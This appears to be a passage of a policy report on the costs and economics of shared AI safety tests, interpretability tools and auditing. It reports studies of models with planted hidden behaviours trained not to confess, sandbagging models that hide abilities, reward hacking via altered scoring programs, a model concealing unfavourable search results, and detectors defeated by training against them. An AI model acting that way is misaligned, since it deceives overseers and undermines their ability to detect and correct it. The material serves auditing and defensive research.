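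Sharing a test raises the risk that every developer is misled at once. Suppose that every test has a 10% chance of a fault that hides a dangerous ability, and that faults in separate tests are independent. If five developers build their own tests, an average of 0.5 developers will get a misleading result. The average is the same if they share one test, but the chance that all five are misled rises from 0.001% to 10%. Pooled checking could reduce the chance of a fault. If it halved the chance, the average would fall to 0.25 developers, but there would still be a 5% chance that all five were misled. Abbas and colleagues warn that their own collection could become a single point of failure or lead the whole field to overlook the same abilities.

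A shared grader spreads its errors to every developer that uses it. In the draft jailbreak test, MLCommons reports a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7% for its grader. If these are the shares of unsafe and safe answers, respectively, that the grader gets wrong, a model that gives unsafe answers 10% of the time would appear to do so 35% of the time, and one that gives them 20% of the time would appear to do so about 40% of the time. The second model's true rate is twice as high, but its measured rate is only about five percentage points higher. Developers can correct for this if they know the grader's error rates on their own models, which requires people to label a sample of answers.

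A suite can also work as designed and still measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) argues that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a developer could appear to improve safety by training a more capable model. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, raises the same problem, citing meta-analyses that link many safety benchmarks to capability. It also notes that AILuminate and two other widely used suites test single exchanges, whereas an attacker can keep trying over a long conversation.

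Before adopting a safety test suite, a group of developers can use existing results to check how strongly models' scores on it correlate with their general ability. A strong correlation is not always a fault, since a more capable model may really be better at recognising a harmful request. But it makes a rising score weak evidence that anyone's safety work has succeeded.

### Elicitation

A shared scaffold holds one condition constant, but it may suit some models better than others. Batzner and colleagues compared the scaffolds Claude Code and CORE-Agent on a hard version of CORE-Bench. Claude Code was cheaper with both Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, but it substantially raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's. A comparison using only one scaffold would therefore have favoured one of the models.

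Leaving out elicitation does not solve this. The maintainers of Inspect Evals use plain model responses for consistency, but Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt may suit some models more than others. For claims about what a model can do, OpenAI recommends testing with the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably use. If two models are tested with different tuned setups, the results compare whole systems, and OpenAI advises testers to label them that way.

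Testers should also report the average cost of a successful attack, which they can estimate by dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate. For example, if an attack works 5% of the time and each attempt costs $20, one success costs $400 on average. Many attackers could spend that much, so the 5% success rate alone can make the risk look smaller than it is.

Some parts of elicitation are well suited to sharing. AISI has published a protocol for running elicitation experiments, listed in its *Science of Evaluations*, and OpenAI advises outside evaluators on getting the best performance from its models. Open tools can also be a starting point for private work. When AISI's experts attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards, they used Codex to build a custom scaffold that kept the jailbreak in place across turns. Publishing such a finished attack could help criminals, which is a good reason to keep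 it private even when the underlying tool is open. Small developers benefit from a shared baseline because they may have nobody to tune a scaffold, but a developer with a specialist team should go further before concluding that its model lacks an ability.

### Tests that need inside information

Some tests require more than sending questions to a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for outside evaluators.

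| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it may be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black box: send queries and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey box: see some internal values, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White box: examine all internal values and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

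Deeper access to a model can reveal abilities that evaluators would miss if they only asked it questions. It also creates risks for the developer, since an evaluator could work out parts of the model's design from its word probabilities, or accidentally carry knowledge from one client to another. Developers can reduce these risks by letting evaluators run approved analyses through a controlled interface, without handing over the model.

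How long outside evaluators can use a model and how deep their access goes vary separately. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, reports that Google DeepMind gave one evaluator more than three weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but gave no evaluator more than black-box access with the safety filters off. OpenAI's longest access was between two and three weeks, and it gave some evaluators a version of its model trained to answer harmful requests. AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Under some of these terms, evaluators could not have run a test that needs retraining or a long investigation, however good its items were.

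A developer can share the design of such a test, but often cannot share the test itself. The test items may depend on the developer's training data, staff procedures or the software that monitors its agents. Removing these details to protect secrets may also remove what the test is meant to examine.

### Weaknesses of in-house tests

Tests built in-house avoid many of these difficulties but have their own problems. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) describes three. The first is commercial pressure. A company that wants to launch a model has a reason to design tests that confirm it is ready and to cut short the search for failures. The second is a shared blind spot. Internal teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who may not anticipate how a child or a person with cognitive decline would respond to a chatbot. The third is that testing before release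 reveals little about what happens over months of use.

Williams and Scurrell argue for these points but do not measure how often they cause in-house tests to fail. A common suite might not solve these problems either, since similar people may write it and a developer may still run it only once before release. The strongest evidence against relying on in-house tests is that outsiders usually have no other results to compare them with. Reuel and colleagues found that, in the data behind Evaluation Cards, only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark.

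### Intermediate arrangements

Developers can get a second opinion on their models' safety without building a shared test suite. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that they looked for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong), self-preservation, support for human misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests and oversight. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini among the models tested.

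Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI found serious misalignment. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse. VentureBeat instead groups o4-mini with the reasoning models that resisted jailbreaks. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a model can resist a jailbreak and still comply with a direct harmful request. The difference shows how hard it is to summarise tests that share no common measure.

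An exchange of this kind lets each company keep its test items private, but it doesn't produce a common score, and the testers are competitors. The models were already public, so the findings came too late to affect their first release.

Another option is to have outsiders review an in-house method instead of repeating it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. To find out whether an attacker could retrain the model to a dangerous level of biological or cyber ability, OpenAI tried to do so itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the computing infrastructure and skills to repeat such an experiment. OpenAI therefore gave outside reviewers the details of its method and records of the test runs. Over several weeks, the reviewers recommended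 improvements. OpenAI adopted some in the final procedure and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

METR did a similar review of Anthropic's argument that its deployed models posed very little risk of sabotage. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published that review alongside their own conclusions in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Such reviews cost less than a second experiment and can show that a test measures the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that they cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. It recommends reviewing a method early, while the developer can still change the design. Reviewers could then ask to repeat a small part of the experiment, especially where a result is close to a danger threshold.

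*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that an embedded evaluator's access should match that of employees who do the same kind of risk work, and that a company should explain any access it refuses. In an early pilot in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about.

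Being on site does not guarantee enough access. During the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months, which would let evaluators check whether a company has fixed earlier problems. Continuous assessment would take more staff time and expose more confidential information than a short visit. The evidence that it works comes mainly from small pilots, so a company could reasonably begin with one area, such as agent monitoring, and expand from there.

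### Choosing for two tests

Suppose a developer needs to test whether its model refuses harmful requests and whether its training process rewards the model for cheating, for example by changing a scoring program instead of solving the task. The table gives a reasonable choice for each layer.

| Layer | Refusal test | Training test |
|---|---|---|
| Result format | Shared | Shared for totals, private for individual records |
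| Harness | Shared | In-house, connected to the training system |
| Test items | Shared, with private additions | In-house |
| Elicitation | Shared attacks first, then private ones | In-house |
| Outside check | Third-party evaluator with black-box access | Method review, then an embedded evaluator |

The refusal test is a good one to share because most developers need one and it doesn't depend on how they trained their models. The developer could start with a suite such as AILuminate and add requests that reflect its own product, including long conversations. It should also add harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Staff should label a few hundred of the model's answers by hand to measure the shared grader's errors. People who know the developer's filters should attack them, and the developer should keep the successful attacks private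 until it has fixed the weaknesses.

For the training test, the developer would take a sample of its own training tasks and look for attempts that earned a high reward by cheating. It would repeat this at several checkpoints to see whether cheating became more common. Another company would have different tasks, scoring programs and records, so adapting the test would cost about as much as building a new one. B − A in the earlier formula would be close to zero, so sharing would not be cheaper for any realistic number of developers.

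The company can still share its definition of cheating and its method for detecting it. Outside reviewers should examine both before the first run. An embedded evaluator could later choose a sample of training records, label them without seeing the company's labels, and compare the two sets. If the labels often disagree, the company should settle the definition before interpreting the trend, because counting cheats differently could turn an apparent improvement into a worsening.

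## When shared interpretability and auditing tools pay off

The code of an interpretability tool, like that of a shared harness, is free to copy. But many of these tools include a component that someone has to train for a particular model, which requires access to the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). Auditing tools that only send prompts to a model or analyze its transcripts don't need this training. How much sharing saves therefore depends on the kind of tool and on how many people study the same model.

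### Training a tool for each model

Sparse autoencoders are a good example. Each layer of a language model turns every token of text into a long list of numbers called activations. Individual activations are hard to interpret, possibly because the model holds more concepts than there are numbers in the list, so each number contributes to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts the list into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it. One feature in Google's tools responds to online scams and fraudulent emails.

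If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder calculates the features f, then uses them to make x̂, an approximate copy of x:

f = σ(Ex + a)

x̂ = Df + b

The autoencoder learns E, D, a and b in training, and σ sets weak features to zero. Training looks for values that minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀.

The first term is the error in the copy. The second is the number of active features multiplied by λ, which the researchers choose. A higher λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate copy. The learned numbers fit one location in one model, so covering a whole model takes many autoencoders.

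*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google DeepMind trained more than 400 autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different numbers of active features. The work used over 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of stored activations. Storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them, so the team could save money by training many autoencoders from the same stored data. An outside group starting from scratch would have to generate the activations again, but Google DeepMind spared others this expense by releasing the trained autoencoders under a free licence.

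The next generation of models, Gemma 3, needed a new set of autoencoders. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as the original Gemma Scope, and more than a trillion trained parameters. The release covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models (Google DeepMind, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*). The team reused some work by fine-tuning each base model's autoencoders for its chat version. For the later Gemma 4 models, the public interpretability platform Neuronpedia (2026) lists a set credited to a single researcher, David Chanin.

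*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 to study how further training changes a model. Google DeepMind says the first Gemma Scope enabled research on hallucination, on secrets stored in models and on training safer models. Outsiders can't train similar tools for Claude or GPT-6 unless the developers give them access to the models' internals.

Sharing interpretability tools saves more when more groups study the same model. Suppose, for illustration, that the software for a set of autoencoders costs $0.4 million to write, and training a set for one model costs $1.0 million. If 20 research groups want to study the same open model, one shared set saves them $19 million in training costs. Five developers with one private model each would spend $7.0 million separately and $5.4 million with shared software, because each still has to train its own set. If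 each developer made four models a year, the totals would be $22.0 million and $20.4 million, a saving of only 7%. In the earlier break-even formula, this is the case where adapting the shared tool costs nearly as much as building one.

### Shared resources and their funding

Researchers also need somewhere to run large models and a way to browse the features. Neuronpedia lets users search more than 50 million features and other internal vectors, test them on their own text, and strengthen or weaken them to see how the model's behaviour changes.

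The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) hosts shared copies of large AI models because it would be prohibitively expensive for every scientist to run a private copy, as Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* explains. Researchers send in experiments that read or change the calculations inside the models. According to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, the open models it offers include Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters.

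Circuit-tracing tools map the steps between a prompt and an answer. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the map could show whether the model first identified Texas. Members of Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote an open-source version, Circuit Tracer, which Neuronpedia added to its platform in June 2025, according to its *The Residual Stream* (2026). Circuit Tracer uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate a layer's calculation instead of copying its activations. Like autoencoders, they have to be trained for each model.

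Petri and Docent work without access to a model's weights. In Petri, one AI model, the auditor, puts the target model through simulated scenarios, and another, the judge, scores the transcripts for deception, sycophancy and other misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri* describes a first trial on 14 frontier models with 111 starting instructions. Users pay for the auditor and the judge as well as the target. Petri 3.0 has an add-on that tests a model with its real system prompt and scaffold, so that the model is less likely to recognise the test.

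Docent, a tool from the non-profit Transluce, uses AI to read transcripts of agent runs and answer questions about them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes how HAL's researchers used Docent to look for obstacles in the test environment, failures to follow instructions and attempts to game the benchmark. They wrote the criteria as decision trees, had GPT-5 apply them to every run they analysed, and compared success rates in runs with and without each problem.

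| Resource | Who pays | Who maintains it | Published use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | Donors, including Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic | Decode Research | Research on open models |
| NDIF | US National Science Foundation, through a $9 million grant | Northeastern University and partners | Research on open models |
| Circuit Tracer | Anthropic's fellowship programme, for the original work | Its authors and collaborators, with Neuronpedia hosting a web version | Research on how models reach answers |
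| Petri | Anthropic, for the original work | Meridian Labs, a non-profit | Alignment assessments of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 |
| Docent | Transluce's donors and customers | Transluce | Safety analysis of Claude 4 before release |

Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs so that people would see its results as neutral. The AI Security Institute had already made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models sabotage AI research. Transluce says more than 25 organisations have used Docent, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and government evaluators.

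Most of the funding for shared tools could go elsewhere. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has already deprioritized fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, though it still released Gemma Scope 2. Transluce was trying to raise $11 million for a year's work and earned only about 20% of its funding. Some tools are by-products of a business. Goodfire has released free autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B, and its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the company's investors. A developer that relies on any of these tools for release decisions should employ someone who could maintain a copy.

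### Whether the tools help auditors

Researchers can test auditing tools by planting a flaw in a model and asking an auditor to find it. In one 2025 game, three of four human teams found a hidden objective. But people are slow, and they can't repeat a game once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor.

The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour in two ways, using example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the auditor's ten guesses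 was right.

| Tools | Weights needed | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words are already written | No | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries of Petri transcripts | No | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to activations meant to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

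A second AI model wrote the prompts for the three best methods. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, none of the three methods improved on chat alone. The auditor never used the text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. Developers of shared tools may therefore need to put as much effort into making them easy to use as into the underlying technique.

Sparse autoencoders added little on average, but they sometimes helped. On models that were sceptical of AI regulation, had been trained on documents and had received the weaker training against confession, they raised successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, though two of the black-box methods reached 15. Petri scored low because auditors who read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often and followed up the wrong leads. Its standard scenarios also focused on high-stakes sabotage, which most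 of these models had not learned.

Results also depend on the flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar test on models with planted biases in clinical decisions. All three interpretability methods helped the auditor find racial bias, but steering, which changes a model's activations as it answers, lowered recovery of age bias by 0.21. Each use of an interpretability tool also took two turns that the auditor could have spent questioning the model.

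Human auditors have struggled too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train five models, some of which hid their abilities in tests, and another team try to identify which ones did. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, which is worse than chance. At an illustrative $150 an hour, that labour would cost $36,000. Detectors that used the models' activations looked more promising than questioning the models, but they also raised false alarms. The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after they knew the answers, so we can't tell from this experiment whether those would have changed the outcome.

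Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones because narrow training can leave clear traces inside a model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted in *Would this change your answer?*. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

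They then gave an AI agent the original conversation and asked whether a proposed change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Access to sparse autoencoders or either of two other activation-reading tools did not improve its predictions. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the agent used the tools. The relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour usually both appeared in the tools' outputs, but a statement that one caused the other almost never did.

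This is a demanding test of one use of the tools, and they could still reveal a problem no auditor had thought to look for. But a complete investigation that changed prompts and measured the effects cost about $1 to $2 in model usage. To be worth paying for, an interpretability tool that costs much more should find flaws that such experiments miss.

### A regulator and a developer compared

A regulator without access to the weights can use Petri, Docent and the best methods from AuditBench. It would need more than an ordinary chat window, because the auditor must be able to send raw text or write the start of the model's answer. The developer can allow both without handing over the weights. This access would probably be a better first request than a full set of interpretability tools.

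The regulator should not treat a clean audit as proof of safety. If a model has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, and an audit would find that flaw 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean audit lowers the chance of a flaw to about 4.5%. On the hardest group of models in AuditBench, the average success rate was 22.2%. At that rate, a clean audit would lower the chance only to about 8%.

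For deeper checks, the regulator could ask to run experiments through an interface like NDIF's. Bau Lab describes NNsight, NDIF's software, as a way to probe and modify a model without holding its weights. The regulator would still need autoencoders or other detectors for that particular model, and the developer might be the only one able to train them. An outside evaluator could test these tools by planting a flaw in a copy of the model and seeing whether the regulator can use them to find it.

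A developer with its own tools and full access to its models saves less from sharing, but it gains a way to check its work. It can test its private tools on AuditBench's public models and use Petri to compare its models with competitors'. An outside team can then repeat the Petri tests.

In-house tools can also reveal what a transcript alone does not. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 left unfavourable search results about AI safety out of its summary. Anthropic concluded from the model's internal activity that the model regarded the omission as "a form of concealment or deception" (quoted in dave-engineer, 2025). The summary alone might have looked like carelessness. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis without access to the model's internals, so an embedded evaluator would be well placed to check it.

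Even a developer with full access may find that a tool works less well on a real model than in published tests. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports that these oracles do much worse without a safe base model to build them from. Researchers who plant a flaw in a model still have the original, but a developer looking for an unknown flaw may have no version it can trust. It is also unclear whether an oracle trained on an early checkpoint can audit a later one. If it can, the developer could spread its cost over the whole training run.

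### Training against a tool

A leaked test item loses value because a model may learn the answer. An interpretability tool has no answer to memorise, so publishing its code does less direct damage. The danger is that a developer will use the tool's output as a training signal. If the developer penalises a model whenever a detector flags signs of deception, the model may become less deceptive, or its activations may change so that the detector misses the deception. The number of flags falls in both cases, so it is no longer good evidence of honesty.

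AuditBench offers indirect evidence that training can weaken these tools. Among models trained on documents, interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% after the weaker training against confession. After the stronger training, the tools lowered it by 3.5 percentage points compared with chat alone. That training penalised confessions and did not target the tools, so training directly against a tool could have a larger effect. Taylor and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because the team building the models deliberately gave some of them harmless quirks that set off the auditors' detectors.

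A leaked test item can mislead testers about any model trained on it, but the other items may still work, and test writers can replace the leaked one. By contrast, training a model against a detector can make all of the detector's readings on that model unreliable, even on new prompts, while the same method remains useful on other developers' models. Training a new detector on the altered model might restore the method, provided that the signs of deception remain in another form.

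A developer can reduce the risk by reserving at least one detector that it doesn't use to train the model or choose a checkpoint. It should also tell outside evaluators which tools it did use for training and checkpoint selection. The reserved detector's code can be public as long as nobody uses its readings to shape the model. If the developer has stored the model's activations, it can train the reserved detector without paying to generate them again.

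## Why developers underpay for common tests, and what changes that

A group of developers may never build a shared test, even if it would save them money. Each developer wants the test but would rather have the others pay for it. Economists have modelled this problem since the 1950s, and their results help explain when voluntary payment works and which remedies are worth trying.

### Who pays when payment is voluntary

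Paul Samuelson described the basic problem in 1954. A group should keep spending on a public good until the last dollar brings its members a combined dollar of benefit. A member acting alone counts only its own benefit, so it stops sooner. If another dollar spent on a test is worth 30 cents to each of five developers, the group gains $1.50, but no single developer would spend the dollar.

Esposito and Zhang apply this reasoning to AI benchmarks. Let I be the amount spent on a test, B how accurately the test measures models, V the value of that accuracy to everyone who relies on it, and C the cost. The best level of spending for society satisfies

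V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I).

A private builder receives only a fraction α of the value, so it chooses the level at which

αV′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I).

Suppose a builder can make four improvements to a test at $0.5 million each, with total values to society of $4.0 million, $2.0 million, $1.0 million and $0.4 million. The first three are worth more than they cost. But a builder that captures 20% of the value gets $0.8 million from the first and only $0.4 million from the second, which is less than its cost, so it stops after one. Underpayment can therefore lead to a poor test as well as to no test at all. The upkeep problems at Inspect Evals fit this pattern.

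In the earlier example, five developers can each build an in-house test for $1.0 million, or share one that costs $2.5 million to build and $0.3 million for each developer to adapt. None of them would build the shared test alone, because that would cost $2.8 million. If they split the building cost evenly, each pays $0.8 million, including adaptation. The table shows what happens if some refuse to pay but can still use the finished test.

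| Developers paying | Cost to each payer | Compared with in-house testing | Cost to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.8 million | Saves $0.2 million | No non-payers |
| 4 | $0.925 million | Saves $0.075 million | $0.3 million |
| 3 | $1.13 million | Loses $0.13 million | $1.0 million, because the others abandon the shared test |

An arrangement in which all five developers pay is unstable, because any one of them can cut its cost from $0.8 million to $0.3 million by dropping out while the other four keep paying. Once one has dropped out, the other four have a reason to stay, because a second departure would send everyone back to in-house testing. The shared test can therefore survive one free-rider, and every developer would like to be the free-rider. If each has an independent 20% chance of holding out, two or more will do so about 26% of the time, in which case the test will not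 get built.

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups supply such goods more easily than large ones, partly because members notice who has not paid. Five developers are a small group, and they will face the same decision again when the test needs replacing. If one refuses to pay this year, the others may be less willing to pay its share next time.

An outside grant may help less than its size suggests. In Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian's 1986 model of voluntary giving, if a government taxes contributors and spends the money on the good they support, they cut their own gifts by the same amount, provided that nobody's tax exceeds their original gift. In the example, a grant can replace developers' money simply because the test has a fixed price. If a donor gives $0.5 million, the developers need to find only $2.0 million. Three payers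 would then each face costs of about $0.97 million, just below the in-house cost, so the test could still be funded with two free-riders. Each of the three would pay slightly more than each of the four payers did without the grant, and the second free-rider would get the grant's whole benefit.

### When the other payers are competitors

The calculation so far ignores any business a developer loses by helping its competitors. Suppose each rival using the shared test costs a developer some business, perhaps because the rival can release a model sooner. With all five paying, a developer saves $0.2 million and helps four rivals, so a loss of more than $50,000 per rival exceeds the saving. If one of the five uses the test without paying, the break-even loss for each payer falls to $18,750 per rival.

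Developers can have reason to share tests even with competitors. A competitor would usually have built its own test anyway, so the shared one mainly saves it money. A serious accident at one company could also bring lawsuits and regulation for every developer, so each has a reason to want the others to test well.

These side effects may matter more than the price of the test. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) puts the capital spending of top AI companies at $19 billion to $100 billion each. A company that spends $19 billion would hardly notice $0.5 million for a shared test. If it refuses, the reason is more likely to be secrecy, staff time or loss of control, which a cheaper test would not address.

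### Why companies release tests anyway

Developers do give tests and tools away, and credibility is one of the easiest motives to document. Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs for that reason, and also gained outside maintenance for a tool it still uses. The best evidence for the value of outside bug-fixing comes from AISI, a government body that has improved Inspect using its users' bug reports.

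Hiring is a plausible motive for a company to release its tools, because researchers who have used them will already know them when they join. This is an inference from the incentive, and a company might release the same tools for other reasons.

A company may also want to influence the standard that others will apply to it. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies were developing an idea from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for a self-regulatory body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. Companies that help found such a body would have an early say in its tests.

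It is harder to tell whether they also hope to head off government regulation. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, AI companies have asked Washington for more safety rules while seeking exemptions from competition law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubts their sincerity. His suspicion isn't evidence of their motives, and their public requests for regulation don't settle the question.

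Finally, a developer may promote tests on which its own models do well. Esposito and Zhang model this with the weight ω that a benchmark gives to an item:

ω = ω⁰ + λℓa.

Here ω⁰ is the weight without any influence, ℓ is the effort a company puts into influencing the design, λ is how easily that effort sways the designers, and a shows whether the item favours the company. The incentive to interfere grows with λ and with the rewards for a high score. Suppose one model scores 80 on cyber tasks and 60 on biology, while a rival scores 60 and 80. With equal weights, both average 70. If the first developer gets the cyber weight raised to 60%, its model wins by 72 to 68.

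Esposito and Zhang expect companies to do this mostly by influencing which items go into a test, which is harder to notice than changes to the weights. Their theoretical result shows that the incentive exists. Finding out whether companies act on it would require a separate study comparing the tests they promote with the tests they ignore. In the meantime, a group can limit the danger by agreeing on the items and weights before anyone sees the scores.

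### What developers have contributed

The clearest example of pooled money is the AI Safety Fund. It started in October 2023 and has more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. The fund's call for proposals, *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), told applicants that they would not be disqualified for criticising its funders.

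The fund announced its first grants in April 2024. In December 2025 it announced over $5 million for a second group of 11 grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals (the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). The average grant was about $450,000. Judging by their titles, at least five of the 11 projects produce evaluations or benchmarks, including SecureBio's tests of whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The rest include work on monitoring and oversight, so only part of the money went to common tests.

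Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum now runs the fund itself. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety and security research. The change makes the fund less independent of the companies that pay into it, because those companies founded the Forum.

The sums are small beside other money in the field. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, one non-profit, runs on a $36 million philanthropic grant. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each developer could pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or about $10 million to $50 million for a top company. One such payment would at least match the AI Safety Fund's stated minimum of $10 million, which eight contributors supplied together.

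Developers also contribute in kind, as Google DeepMind did when it paid for the computing behind Gemma Scope and released the result. They can also give evaluators credit for using their models, which can be valuable because work like the Hugging Face investigation requires a great deal of model use. Credit costs a developer less than the same amount in cash if the list price is above the cost of running the model. But OpenAI credits can't pay for tests of Claude or for an evaluator's salaries, so credits are a poor substitute for money when the aim is a test that covers every developer.

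### Five remedies

Each remedy changes what a developer pays if it joins or refuses. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the other four developers pay what the arrangement requires.

| Arrangement | Cost if the developer joins | Cost if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Even split, open to everyone | $0.8 million | $0.3 million |
| Members-only access | $0.8 million | $1.0 million for an in-house test |
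| Donor matches each dollar, open to everyone | $0.55 million | $0.3 million |
| Dominant user or government pays | $0.3 million | Nothing to refuse |
| Legal duty to pay | $0.8 million | $0.8 million plus any penalty |

**Members-only access** is the only voluntary arrangement in the table that makes refusing to pay more expensive than paying. It turns the test into a club good. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a similar arrangement at the Frontier Model Forum, whose member firms voluntarily share information with each other. In 2025 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A club for tests would need a server that keeps non-members out, and if the server added more than $1.0 million to the total cost, the five developers would lose their whole saving. The club could still admit university groups free,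 because it needs to exclude only those who would pay if they couldn't get free access.

**Matching contributions** make it more likely that a test gets built. If a donor matches developers' contributions dollar for dollar, the developers have to find only $1.25 million, and even two of them could do so for less than the cost of in-house tests. A developer that drops out when everyone else is paying saves $0.25 million instead of $0.5 million. That is still a reason to free-ride, and the test can now be built even if three developers do. A donor who wants broad participation should combine the match with members-only access.

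A **dominant user** may pay for a whole shared test if the test is worth enough to it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) uses Olson's term "privileged group" for actors able and motivated to supply a good whatever others do. In the example, the shared test costs $1.8 million more than an in-house test, so a developer would build it alone only if reputation, influence over the standard and outside help were worth more than that to it. AISI played this role with Inspect. The weakness is that a single payer can design the test for its own needs or lose interest, as Google DeepMind did with fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

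With **public purchase**, developers don't have to agree among themselves. A government that bought the test for $2.5 million would save the developers $3.5 million in total, and its own regulator could use the test too. Taxpayers might reasonably object to paying for something that saves large companies money. Public buyers can also underpay for upkeep, as AISI did with Inspect Evals.

A **legal mandate** can deal with developers that hold out. But if the law only requires companies to run a common test, it leaves open who builds the test, and each company would still prefer another to pay. Requiring companies to contribute settles this, though the law then also needs rules on who collects the money and who chooses the evaluators.

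For five developers of similar size, members-only access looks like the best first choice because it needs neither a donor nor a new law. Public money is a better fit for software such as Inspect, because excluding users would save nothing and would lose their bug reports.

### Competition law

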